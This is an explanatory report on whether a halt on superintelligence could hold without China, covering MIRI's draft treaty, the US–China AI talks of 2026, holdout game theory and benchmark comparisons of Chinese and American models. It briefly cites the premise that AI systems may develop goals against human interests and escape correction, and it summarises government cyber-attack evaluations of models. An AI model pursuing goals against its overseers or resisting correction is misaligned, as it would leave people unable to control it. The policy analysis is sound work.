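# Could a Global Halt on Superintelligence Work Without China?

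## Superintelligence, the proposed halt and the state of US–China talks

Superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built one, but several companies that make frontier models (the most capable general AI models at a given time) explicitly aim to. Most of those companies are American, and their Chinese competitors are some months behind. President Donald Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and as ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports, his administration now also uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI of every kind. When American officials refer to a "super intelligence dialogue", they therefore mean talks about AI in general.

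Some researchers want governments to stop work on superintelligence, in the narrow sense, before anyone succeeds. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, thinks building it with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, seems prone to produce systems whose goals conflict with human interests, and that people could not correct the mistake once systems passed some level of ability. MIRI's researchers also fear a feedback loop once AI systems can do AI research. Many who reject a halt doubt the premise. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and argue that keeping it out of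 most hands would concentrate power and make societies more fragile. Others object because of the rivalry between the United States and China. Trump called existential fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to help China win, while Chinese state-backed media called a warning by Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, a scare tactic to help the United States win.

### How an AI model is made

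A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The weights start out random. In a training run, computers feed the model text, compare its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjust all the weights slightly to improve its predictions. After trillions of words, the model has learned a great deal about language and the world. In post-training, developers use worked examples, human ratings and problems with checkable answers to turn this text predictor into a system that answers questions or carries out tasks.

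Training and running an AI model both consist of arithmetic, and one arithmetic operation is a FLOP. Researchers call the computing power this takes "compute" and measure a training run by its total FLOP. According to MIRI's *Summary* of its proposal, by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros), beginning with OpenAI's GPT-4.

Since chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), after the H100, a chip that Nvidia first shipped in 2022. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the kind of arithmetic common in training. Ten thousand of them running at full speed would perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about 12 days. Real runs take a few times longer because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. To shorten the wait, manufacturers place stacks of memory chips, called high-bandwidth memory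 (HBM), right beside the processor. Very few firms can make this equipment. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the machines TSMC needs come only from ASML in the Netherlands. This is why export controls, rules that forbid or license the sale of chips, chipmaking tools or computing services to a country, can have an effect.

Compute is the easiest ingredient to count, but developers can get by with less of it. Through algorithmic progress, researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with fewer operations. If the requirement halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over three years. Anyone can also download an open-weight model, run it and train it further, and its maker cannot recall it. Where the weights are secret, a competitor with ordinary paid access can still train another model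 on the original's answers. This method, called distillation, reproduces part of the stronger model's ability for far less than the original cost. All three methods shorten the capability lag, the time between an American model reaching a level of ability and a Chinese model matching it.

### What a halt would forbid and allow

A halt is a binding stop on AI development that could lead to superintelligence, with existing and narrow AI still allowed. In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a fifteen-article draft treaty as a worked example. Its first article bars members from developing or deploying superintelligence and from letting anyone in their jurisdiction try. That ban alone would be hard to police, since nobody knows exactly which model would be catastrophic, so the draft ties it to things inspectors can measure.

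| Activity | Rule in MIRI's draft |
|---|---|
| Training run above 10²² FLOP | Developer reports code, data and expected FLOP; US and Chinese inspectors must approve; the treaty's technical body monitors the run and can pause it |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Any training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| More than 16 H100e in one place | Owner must move the chips to a monitored facility |

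The ceiling is at most a tenth of the compute used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, so it would rule out any new frontier model. The 16-chip limit, about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025, corresponds to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory and would not affect household computers. At full theoretical speed, 16 H100s would reach the monitoring threshold in about a week and the absolute ceiling in about two years. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore cheat and train modest models, and the proposal relies on those models staying harmless.

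That holds only as long as algorithms do not improve much, so the draft also restricts research, which is probably its most intrusive feature. Members would control or prohibit work on more efficient AI chips, on training spread across many small sites, and on methods that sharply raise the abilities of general-purpose AI or cut the compute it needs. MIRI estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and hopes the rules can be narrow enough to spare other fields.

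People could still legally use today's AI systems, and companies could develop narrow ones for medical diagnosis, scientific discovery or industrial automation. The technical body could authorise specialised training runs, such as those for safety research or medicine, and revise the thresholds as the science advanced. Members would accept inspectors in data centres and chip factories, short-notice inspections of suspicious sites and protected channels for whistleblowers. The United States and China would also use their own intelligence services to check on each other.

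MIRI would keep all this in force until AI development can proceed safely, which it thinks could take decades. A member could leave after twelve months' notice, and the others could use that time to make sure it did not keep the means to pursue superintelligence. The draft requires members to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to enforce the ban on states that never joined, but does not oblige them to enforce it themselves. Outsiders that joined would gain access to the AI infrastructure the treaty permits. Those caught working on superintelligence could face trade restrictions, frozen assets and visa bans and, as a last resort, targeted cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved.

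### A halt with China outside

MIRI frames its draft as a pact between the United States and China that other countries join later, because it considers these two far ahead of the rest of the world in AI. A halt that every state except China joined would still be global in effect if nobody, including China, built superintelligence while it lasted.

A state that does not join is a holdout, and it can make a halt fail in two ways. A technical pivot could itself build superintelligence while the halt lasts. A political pivot might be unable to do that, but its absence would lead other necessary states to refuse to join or to leave. A state can be one kind of pivot without being the other. For example, a country might have few chips but a neighbouring rival that will not sign without it. Another might have ample chips, but the other states would accept its absence because they believe they can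 contain it.

Whether a holdout poses a technical threat depends heavily on how long the halt lasts. One that would need fifteen years to build superintelligence poses no technical threat to a five-year pause but would defeat a thirty-year one. Its present speed is a poor guide to how long it would need, because during a halt foreign laboratories would stop producing stronger models for it to distil, and the most useful kinds of new foreign research would stop too. It would keep its installed chips, the open-weight models it had downloaded, its engineers and whatever it could manufacture at home. The capability lag measures how fast a follower catches up with a leader that is still advancing, so it is weak evidence of how fast the follower would advance alone.

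### The talks of 2026

Washington and Beijing have a dialogue and the outline of an alert system, but nothing they agreed to in 2026 halts or limits AI development.

The two governments had held one round of talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, and agreed to resume them when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On the flight home, Trump told reporters that he and President Xi Jinping had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". Asked which ones, he replied "Standard guardrails" (The Star, *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi*, 2026). Four days later, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman announced that the two leaders had agreed on talks between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The Chinese side gave no time frame, and Washington had issued no similar statement when the Center for Strategic and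 International Studies reviewed the summit in *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first exchange in September, during a round of trade negotiations in New York, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own account of the result. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to discuss risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026", and a channel for "AI incidents". ChinaTechNews quotes both accounts. The differences are small. However, the White House had also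 declared that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, while the Chinese text uses only "AI".

Neither government defined an incident. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the American negotiators had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, and quotes the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warning that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account tied to the Chinese state broadcaster, set out in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* what the November round might settle: what counts as a major risk, which incidents each side must report and how quickly, and what should follow if a side fails to report. It also wanted more countries to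 have a voice.

Bessent gave the US account of the talks in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and to keep human judgement in command of the technology, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). A week later, it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported.

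Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington announced tighter restrictions on Chinese access to advanced AI chips. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reproduces the official Chinese account, in which Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, and Trump named super intelligence among the areas for cooperation. Trump told NBC that the two had agreed it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to the news aggregator BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he spoke out against global rules that might constrain the technology.

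Bessent reported the most concrete result on 20 November, saying that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI and no major military operation launched without a human (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work in practice, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out a week later in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Such a rule would restrict how armed forces use AI but not what laboratories train.

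It is unclear whether the promised November round took place as a separate meeting. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business press, still described it as scheduled for November five days after the Shenzhen summit. By early December, no account of a separate session, or of an alert sent through the channel, had become public. MIRI's sketch of how its treaty might come about includes secure channels between senior officials and advance notice of major training runs as early steps, with negotiations over verifiable limits on training coming later. The two governments have announced a channel, but not advance notice or negotiations over limits. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they still have tariff cuts and a trade truce to settle.

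## Treaty drafts and game theory: who must join for a halt to hold

No government proposed a halt in the talks of 2026, and the texts that specify who would have to join one come from nonprofits. Three are detailed enough to compare: MIRI's draft, a treaty that accompanied a book on the same subject, and a plan by the campaign group ControlAI. They treat countries that don't join similarly but give China quite different roles.

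### Members and outsiders in the drafts

MIRI's draft treaty makes China a co-founder because MIRI estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the two countries paused together without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest actor would probably need a couple of years. The draft therefore gives the United States and China the only two initial seats on its Executive Council, whose members pay the regular budget. Both must agree to any new decision, and either can veto decisions by the treaty's technical body.

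These privileges give Beijing a reason to join, but they also make the draft unworkable without China. The United States would be the council's only member, and every other country in the treaty would be opening its data centres to a body that answered to Washington. Russia would be very unlikely to sign that, and even France might not. A halt without China would therefore need a treaty with a different governing structure.

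*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, came with *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which does not single out China. The draft creates a council of fifteen seats, five of them for the permanent members of the UN Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). The full membership elects the other ten for two-year terms. Ten members make a quorum, and most decisions need a simple majority, including the decision to inspect a suspicious site at short notice. The other members could therefore outvote China on most decisions, and the council could still operate if China never took its seat. The draft does not list any states that must ratify the treaty before it takes effect.

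Outsiders would face the same rules under both texts. Members would by default refuse to sell them AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and would need authorisation to sell them other chips of the 28-nanometre generation or newer, which go into many ordinary electronics. Under MIRI's version, an outsider could still rent monitored chips in a member state, although MIRI notes that members could end that too. A member that resorted to sabotage or force against an outsider, as a last resort, would have to publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it would stop. Other members promise not to treat such action as aggression, but non-members make no such promise. Such action against a nuclear-armed outsider would be far more dangerous than the legal text implies.

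Taiwan, home of the chipmaker TSMC, needs its own arrangement because few governments recognise it as a state. MIRI would model this on Taiwan's position under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a party to that treaty, but it considers itself bound by it and admits international inspectors.

The main reward for joining is that members may own and make AI chips without other members treating this as a threat. In a post answering the objection that holdouts would defeat the treaty, MIRI also lists access to shared computing clusters for approved uses, along with technical help and cost-sharing for poorer countries. Bans on importing AI services from non-members would stop companies there from undercutting firms that bear the cost of compliance. A member that leaves must first hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines, to prevent states from joining,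 stocking up and then leaving.

Nearly all of this works best on a state that depends on the coalition for chips. A country that can make its own has less to gain by joining and less to lose by staying out, and China is trying hard to become self-sufficient. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, a critique of ControlAI's plan from the standpoint of Chinese politics, predicts that China's incentive to defect will grow as its chip industry matures.

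The plan it criticises, *A Narrow Path* (2024), is meant to hold for at least twenty years. ControlAI insists that states coordinate the response rather than some imposing it on others. The plan begins with a twenty-year moratorium on the most powerful models, which national regulators would enforce through licences and states would back with a treaty. It takes up defection by governments only in its next phase, alongside a joint research project on making advanced AI safe. The critique argues that this is too late. It proposes offering prestige, market access, chips with built-in controls and a share of future benefits from the start, along with sanctions for defectors.

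ControlAI's founder, Miotti, has since put more weight on deterrence. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), he wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home and then build a group of countries that do the same. The group would deter outsiders with export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation. He does not say which countries must join, and the only inducement he offers is the argument that no state has an interest in a technology that could overpower it.

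Milder proposals also assume Chinese membership. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends compulsory audits for models above a compute threshold instead of a ban. The post announcing it, *New AI safety treaty paper out*, says the parties "would need to include the US and China".

### Restraint as a weakest-link good

Economists distinguish public goods by how individual contributions combine. Climate protection depends on total emissions, so if one country does nothing, others can partly make up for it by cutting more. By contrast, Jack Hirshleifer described a low-lying island in 1983 where each landowner builds the stretch of sea wall in front of his own plot. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, and nobody else can help by raising his own wall. Hirshleifer called this a weakest-link good. Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) applied the idea to international cooperation,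 with smallpox eradication as a leading example, because the virus could return to every other country while it still circulated in one.

A halt has the same structure if one accepts its advocates' premise that superintelligence built anywhere endangers everyone. Let r be 1 for a state that refrains from building superintelligence and 0 for one that builds it. The world's restraint, R, is then the smallest value among all the states:

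R = min(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ)

This formula overstates the problem in two ways. It counts states that cannot build superintelligence, such as Iceland, whose refusal to sign would do no direct harm. It also ignores the possibility that others could stop a state that wants to build. If s is 1 where they can and 0 where they cannot, a state's effective restraint is the larger of r and s. The halt holds as long as every state able to build superintelligence either chooses not to or can be stopped.

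China could therefore stay outside without breaking the halt if it lacked the means to build superintelligence, chose not to for its own reasons, or faced a coalition able to stop it. Membership is imperfect evidence of what a state will choose. *Local Detours* sketches how development in China might continue even after China signed. For example, regulators could bend to pressure from laboratories and local officials, or a company could train a model in several pieces, each below the legal threshold, and merge them afterwards. A member that cheats is as dangerous as an equally capable holdout, and probably harder to act against, since the other members will argue about whether it is cheating.

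### Time to threshold: a test for the technical pivot

A short formula gives a rough idea of how long a holdout would need. Let C be the largest training run the state could carry out today and C* the run it would need to produce superintelligence with today's algorithms. The state's hardware grows at a rate g, and the efficiency of its algorithms at a rate a. Better algorithms stand in for more chips, so the two rates add. After t years, the state can do the equivalent of a run of C × e^((g + a)t), and setting this equal to C* gives

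t = ln(C*/C) / (g + a)

Both rates are natural logarithms of the yearly multiple, so a doubling counts as 0.69 and a tripling as 1.10.

Suppose a country can put 100,000 H100e on one run for 100 days and get a third of their peak speed. The run's compute, C, is then about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Suppose also that superintelligence needs a thousand times as much. If hardware doubles and efficiency triples each year, the country's effective compute grows sixfold a year, and it closes the gap in ln(1,000) / ln(6), or about 3.9 years. If efficiency grows only 1.5-fold a year, it takes about 6.3 years.

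| Gap today (C*/C) | Hardware ×2, efficiency ×3 a year | Hardware ×2, efficiency ×1.5 a year | Hardware constant, efficiency ×1.5 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 years | 2.1 years | 5.7 years |
| 1,000 | 3.9 years | 6.3 years | 17.0 years |
| 100,000 | 6.4 years | 10.5 years | 28.4 years |

All these inputs are illustrative. The tripling matches the historical trend MIRI cites for algorithmic progress, which came from a worldwide field whose laboratories read one another's papers. The lower rates are guesses for a holdout that has to rely more on its own research and factories, not estimates for any country.

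The largest unknown is C*. MIRI admits that nobody knows at what scale of training models become dangerous, which is why it sets the legal ceiling so low. Existing clusters might already be able to reach the threshold, in which case t is zero. Present methods might also never produce a dangerous model at any scale, in which case C* does not exist. A tenfold error in C* moves the date by 1.3 years when both hardware and efficiency grow fast, but by 5.7 years when hardware stands still and efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year. Uncertainty about C* therefore shifts the date most when containment is working best.

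Progress also comes in jumps. MIRI cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the number of operations needed to reach a given ability by a factor of 7.2. Another discovery of that size would bring the date forward by about one year on the fast assumptions and almost five years on the slow ones.

With those cautions, a holdout is a technical pivot if t is shorter than the halt. A country that is a thousandfold short and growing fast would defeat a five-year halt, but one whose hardware stayed the same would not. Either would defeat the twenty-year moratorium in *A Narrow Path*. A technical pivot would not necessarily succeed, since it would also need skilled researchers, data and the decision to try. If t is longer than the halt, that gives some reassurance, but not against a new approach to AI that needs little compute.

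The drafts' clauses on outsiders are in effect attempts to lengthen t. Denying chips lowers g, which can turn negative as old chips fail. If the country in the example lost a tenth of its hardware every year while its efficiency grew 1.5-fold, it would need 23 years instead of 17. MIRI's draft lowers a by banning help with restricted research, a ban that members must enforce on their own citizens and companies wherever they work. Destroying nine-tenths of a holdout's chips lowers C and adds as much time as a tenfold wider gap would, which is only 1.3 years on the fast assumptions, so sabotage would have to be repeated. If the coalition could push g + a to zero, the holdout would never arrive, but no draft explains how to stop a determined state's own researchers from improving their algorithms.

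### How a holdout can break a halt without building anything

The political pivot depends on what other governments believe. Take a government deciding whether to halt. It expects a loss L if anyone builds superintelligence, a gain w that would offset part of this if it were the sole builder, and an extra loss d if it had halted while someone else built. If everybody else refrains, building costs it L − w. If somebody else builds, having halted costs it d. With p as its estimate of the chance that all the others refrain, halting is the better choice when

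p > d / (d + L − w)

Suppose, for illustration, that w is 40 and d is 20. A government that greatly fears superintelligence, with L at 100, will halt if it thinks the others are at least 25% likely to refrain. A moderately worried government, with L at 50, will halt only if it thinks they are at least 67% likely to refrain. A government whose expected gain from winning is at least as large as the loss it fears from the technology (w ≥ L) will not halt whatever the others do.

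A state is a political pivot if its absence pushes p below the level that some necessary member requires. If China's refusal lowered Washington's estimate of p from 80% to 40%, a very worried American government would still halt, but a moderately worried one would not. China's chips are the same in both cases. Both governments may also be wrong about what China can do, but the moderately worried one would still refuse to halt.

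The two tests can therefore give opposite answers for the same state. The country in the worst position in the table needs 28 years to build superintelligence, so it cannot defeat a twenty-year halt itself. But if it stays out and a stronger rival refuses foreign inspectors as a result, the halt loses a state that can build superintelligence in time. Conversely, the other states might sign without a country that needs only two years, because they are confident they could shut down its data centres in time. If they are wrong, the halt fails even though no other state refused to join.

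Small outsiders can also gradually weaken a halt. In its post on holdouts, MIRI explains that members must pay to monitor even harmless holdouts, and that this cost discourages countries, particularly small ones, from joining while the coalition is young. Members could secretly move research to places without inspectors. Researchers could emigrate, and since few people can advance frontier AI, losing a handful of them would make a difference. Companies that face untaxed and unregulated competitors abroad would lobby their governments against joining. A large holdout with its own AI industry would create all of these problems at once.

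Much of the American argument against AI treaties already treats China as politically pivotal. A Lawfare article presents American leadership in AI as a military advantage over authoritarian rivals, and says China is actively working to undermine it. For readers who accept this, halting while China continues is the worst outcome, and d is very large. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), writing for the American think tank the National Institute for Public Policy, go further, arguing that Beijing favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat while the United States obeys the law. On that view, a Chinese signature would not raise p at all, and these critics would not support the halt whether or not China signed. Only inspections they trusted could win their support, but MIRI expects each side to suspect the other of hiding chips.

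### Testing the case that China need not join

**A partial halt would still delay superintelligence.** The weakest-link model leaves this out because it treats every halt that eventually fails as worthless. Suppose the leading countries are a hundredfold short of C* and would quadruple their hardware and triple their efficiency each year. Without a halt, they arrive in 1.9 years. If they halt and a holdout that is a thousandfold short continues on the fast assumptions, superintelligence arrives in 3.9 years, a gain of two years. If the halt also slowed the holdout's algorithmic progress to 1.5-fold a year, the gain would be 4.4 years. The gain depends heavily on how much an American halt would slow China, which is an empirical question these figures don't answer.

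A halt of even two years would compare well with racing to stay ahead of China, which MIRI's Aaron Scher said in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* would leave only a couple of months to solve the safety problems. MIRI also accepts that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, though it doubts that this would be enough. The drawback is that the most cautious states would stop while the least cautious continued and built superintelligence first. Members might accept this if they could resume development when the holdout came close, but under MIRI's exit clause, a member that leaves loses its chips. A temporary halt without China would need an easier way out, which would make every member less sure that the others would keep to the halt.

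**China may be far enough behind for a short halt to work without it.** In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) write that if export controls and very strong protection of model weights preserved the American lead, Washington could control frontier development through domestic regulation, "at least in the short term". Being behind affects only C, and t depends on C logarithmically but is inversely proportional to the growth rate. To stay harmless through a twenty-year halt, a holdout with constant hardware and efficiency growing 1.5-fold a year would have to start about 3,300-fold short. If its hardware also doubled every year, it would have to start 3.5 billion-fold short. Nobody should expect such growth to run smoothly for two decades, but the figures show that a wide gap protects a short halt, while a long halt needs the holdout's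 growth to be slow. The capability lag measures neither that gap nor the growth rate, because it is the distance behind a moving leader.

**The United States may be the state that matters most.** The critique of ControlAI's plan suggests that Washington and the leading American laboratories may currently be a bigger obstacle to AI governance than China. Under the formula, too, the state with the largest runs and the fastest growth has the shortest t, so if any holdout can defeat a halt, the United States can. The coalition's enforcement also depends on the United States, because American companies design most AI chips and the coalition could not keep denying chips to outsiders without Washington's cooperation.

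But this objection adds the United States to the list of states that must join without removing any other. Because a halt is a weakest-link problem, an American halt would still leave the world exposed to whichever remaining state had the shortest t. Whether China's t is short enough to make its participation essential depends on its chips, factories and researchers. Scher and Thiergart note that concentrating AI chips in fewer countries, for example through export controls, reduces the number of governments that must take part. Such controls could conceivably make China's participation unnecessary for a halt of a few years, though the United States would still have to join.

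## Benchmark tests: how far Chinese models trail American ones

Most estimates of how close China is to the United States in AI rest on benchmarks, standard sets of tasks that testers give to many models and score the same way. In 2026, analysts using benchmarks have estimated that China trails in capability by anywhere from a few weeks to eight months. Much of that spread comes from which tests they chose and how they converted scores into months.

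### Turning scores into months

Analysts can compare two models' scores on the same day, which gives a gap in points or per cent. They can also look up when the leader first passed the follower's current score, which gives the capability lag in months.

The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kimi K2.6, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. The best American score first passed that on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind on the day it came out. The lag then grew by a day every day until a Chinese laboratory released a better model, and without one it would have reached eight months by mid-July. Estimates made just after a big Chinese release therefore make the lag look shorter than it usually is.

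Epoch AI calculated how far Chinese models trailed American ones on each day from 2023 to late 2025. The lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to fourteen. It peaked in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. American companies made every model that topped Epoch's index in those years.

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models trailed closed ones from January to May 2026. This is a close stand-in for the gap between Chinese and American models because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. The lag was four months if an open model counted as having caught up once its score was statistically hard to distinguish from the older closed model's, and six months if it had to score strictly higher.

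All these figures are backward-looking. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 also estimates a forward-looking lag, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected users, in April 2026. If Chinese progress continues on trend, Chinese models will match it eleven months later, in March 2027, with a 90% range of roughly nine to fourteen months. The same trend lines give a backward-looking lag of only six months, partly because Mythos Preview was well above the previous American trend. The forward-looking lag is more relevant to a halt, but it is a forecast that assumes Chinese laboratories will keep improving at the pace they managed while American ones were also releasing new models.

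### The eight-month estimate

The best-documented estimate comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the flagship model of the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI (2026) found that the model was the most capable Chinese one it had tested so far, and about eight months behind the American frontier.

The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing. CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

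p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A statistical fit estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best explain all the results. Because it accounts for difficulty, models that took somewhat different tests can go on one scale. CAISI's chart covers 35 models and 16 benchmarks and gives equal weight to five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

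On this scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each with a margin of error of 28 points. Every 200 points multiply the odds of solving a task by about three, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The gap is 460 points, or 2.3 steps of 200, and 3^2.3 is about 12.5. GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were therefore about twelve times as good. (CAISI has since described the scale as tenfold per 400 points, which would make it fourteen times.)

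With a twelvefold difference in odds, the gap in success rates depends on how hard the task is. Where DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeds half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. Where DeepSeek succeeds 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 58% of the time. Where DeepSeek succeeds 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 should reach 99%, and someone who saw only such tasks would think the two models nearly equal. The individual results follow this pattern.

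| Test | Task | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (non-public) | Rewrite a program in another programming language | 44% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (non-public set) | Solve abstract puzzles | 46% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve hard hacking challenges | 32% | 71% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix reported faults in real software | 74% | 81% |
| FrontierScience | Answer expert science questions | 74% | 79% |
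| GPQA-Diamond | Answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions | 90% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Solve school competition mathematics | 97% | 100% |

The eight-month figure comes from finding an earlier American model that scored about the same. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025.

Two months later, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, and the lag looked shorter. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it matched GPT-5.2, then six months old, in overall ability, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then a little over four months old, in hacking. But the improvement was uneven. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI built and keeps secret, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, statistically the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

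### Why some rankings show near-parity

Stanford University's *AI Index Report* for 2026 gives a very different impression. In March 2026, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 led the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0, by 2.7%. The figure comes from a leaderboard on which people see two models' answers to the same request and vote for the better one. Claude had 1,503 points, so 2.7% is about 39 points. On such a scale the expected share of wins is

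1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

so users would prefer the American model in about 56% of pairings.

The 56% is informative, but the 2.7% means almost nothing, because the scale's zero is arbitrary. If the operators added 1,000 points to every model's score, the gap would shrink to 1.6% without any model changing. The report's own data also don't show the gap narrowing steadily. In February 2025, DeepSeek-R1 was 0.4% behind OpenAI's o1, so by this measure China was further behind in 2026 than a year before.

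CAISI and the voters were also measuring different abilities. Most people ask a chatbot for things that any leading model does well, and they vote partly on style. A model that fails at a twenty-hour hacking job or at rewriting a large program loses no votes if nobody asks it to do either. The two comparisons also involved different models and dates, but that can hardly explain why the gap was 39 points on the voters' scale and 460 on CAISI's.

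Percentages from other rankings need the same care. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the Chinese shortfall on LiveBench, a set of automatically marked tests, at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) put it at around 3% by October. The trend is probably real, but as models approach full marks on a test, the gap between their scores has to shrink, whatever happens to the gap on harder work.

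The estimated lag for a single model can depend on the index used. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, ranked third in the world on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The analyst scaling01 calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months from that index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months from a preliminary score on Epoch AI's index. The Artificial Analysis index gave 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, which are useful at work but leave out much of what the strongest models can do. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

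Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, took the same release as proof that China had caught up. He rejected the usual estimate of six to eight months and put the gap at weeks, according to flanders-china.be's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. His estimate fits the index on which Kimi K3 did best, but the model's results on hard tasks don't support it.

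### Hacking tests of Kimi K3

The clearest of those results came a week after the release, when the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together. In their ExploitBench tasks, the model has to build a working attack from each of 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The most severe outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 achieved this for 0 of the 41 flaws, against an average of 20 for the most capable American models. ExploitBench also awards credit for partial progress, and on that measure Kimi K3 scored 32% and the leading American models 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

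Kimi K3 solved none of the 41 tasks, while the American success rate was nearly 50%. Chance can't explain a gap this large, even with so few tasks. If Kimi K3's true success rate were 7%, it would fail all 41 only about one time in twenty. Its overall hacking score has a wide margin of error, though, because it rests on this one benchmark.

In another test, the models had to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about twenty hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. The best American models got to step 28.5 on average. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model only a month older than Kimi K3, got to step 11.

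The testers switched off the American models' external safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would get less help from those models than the testers did.

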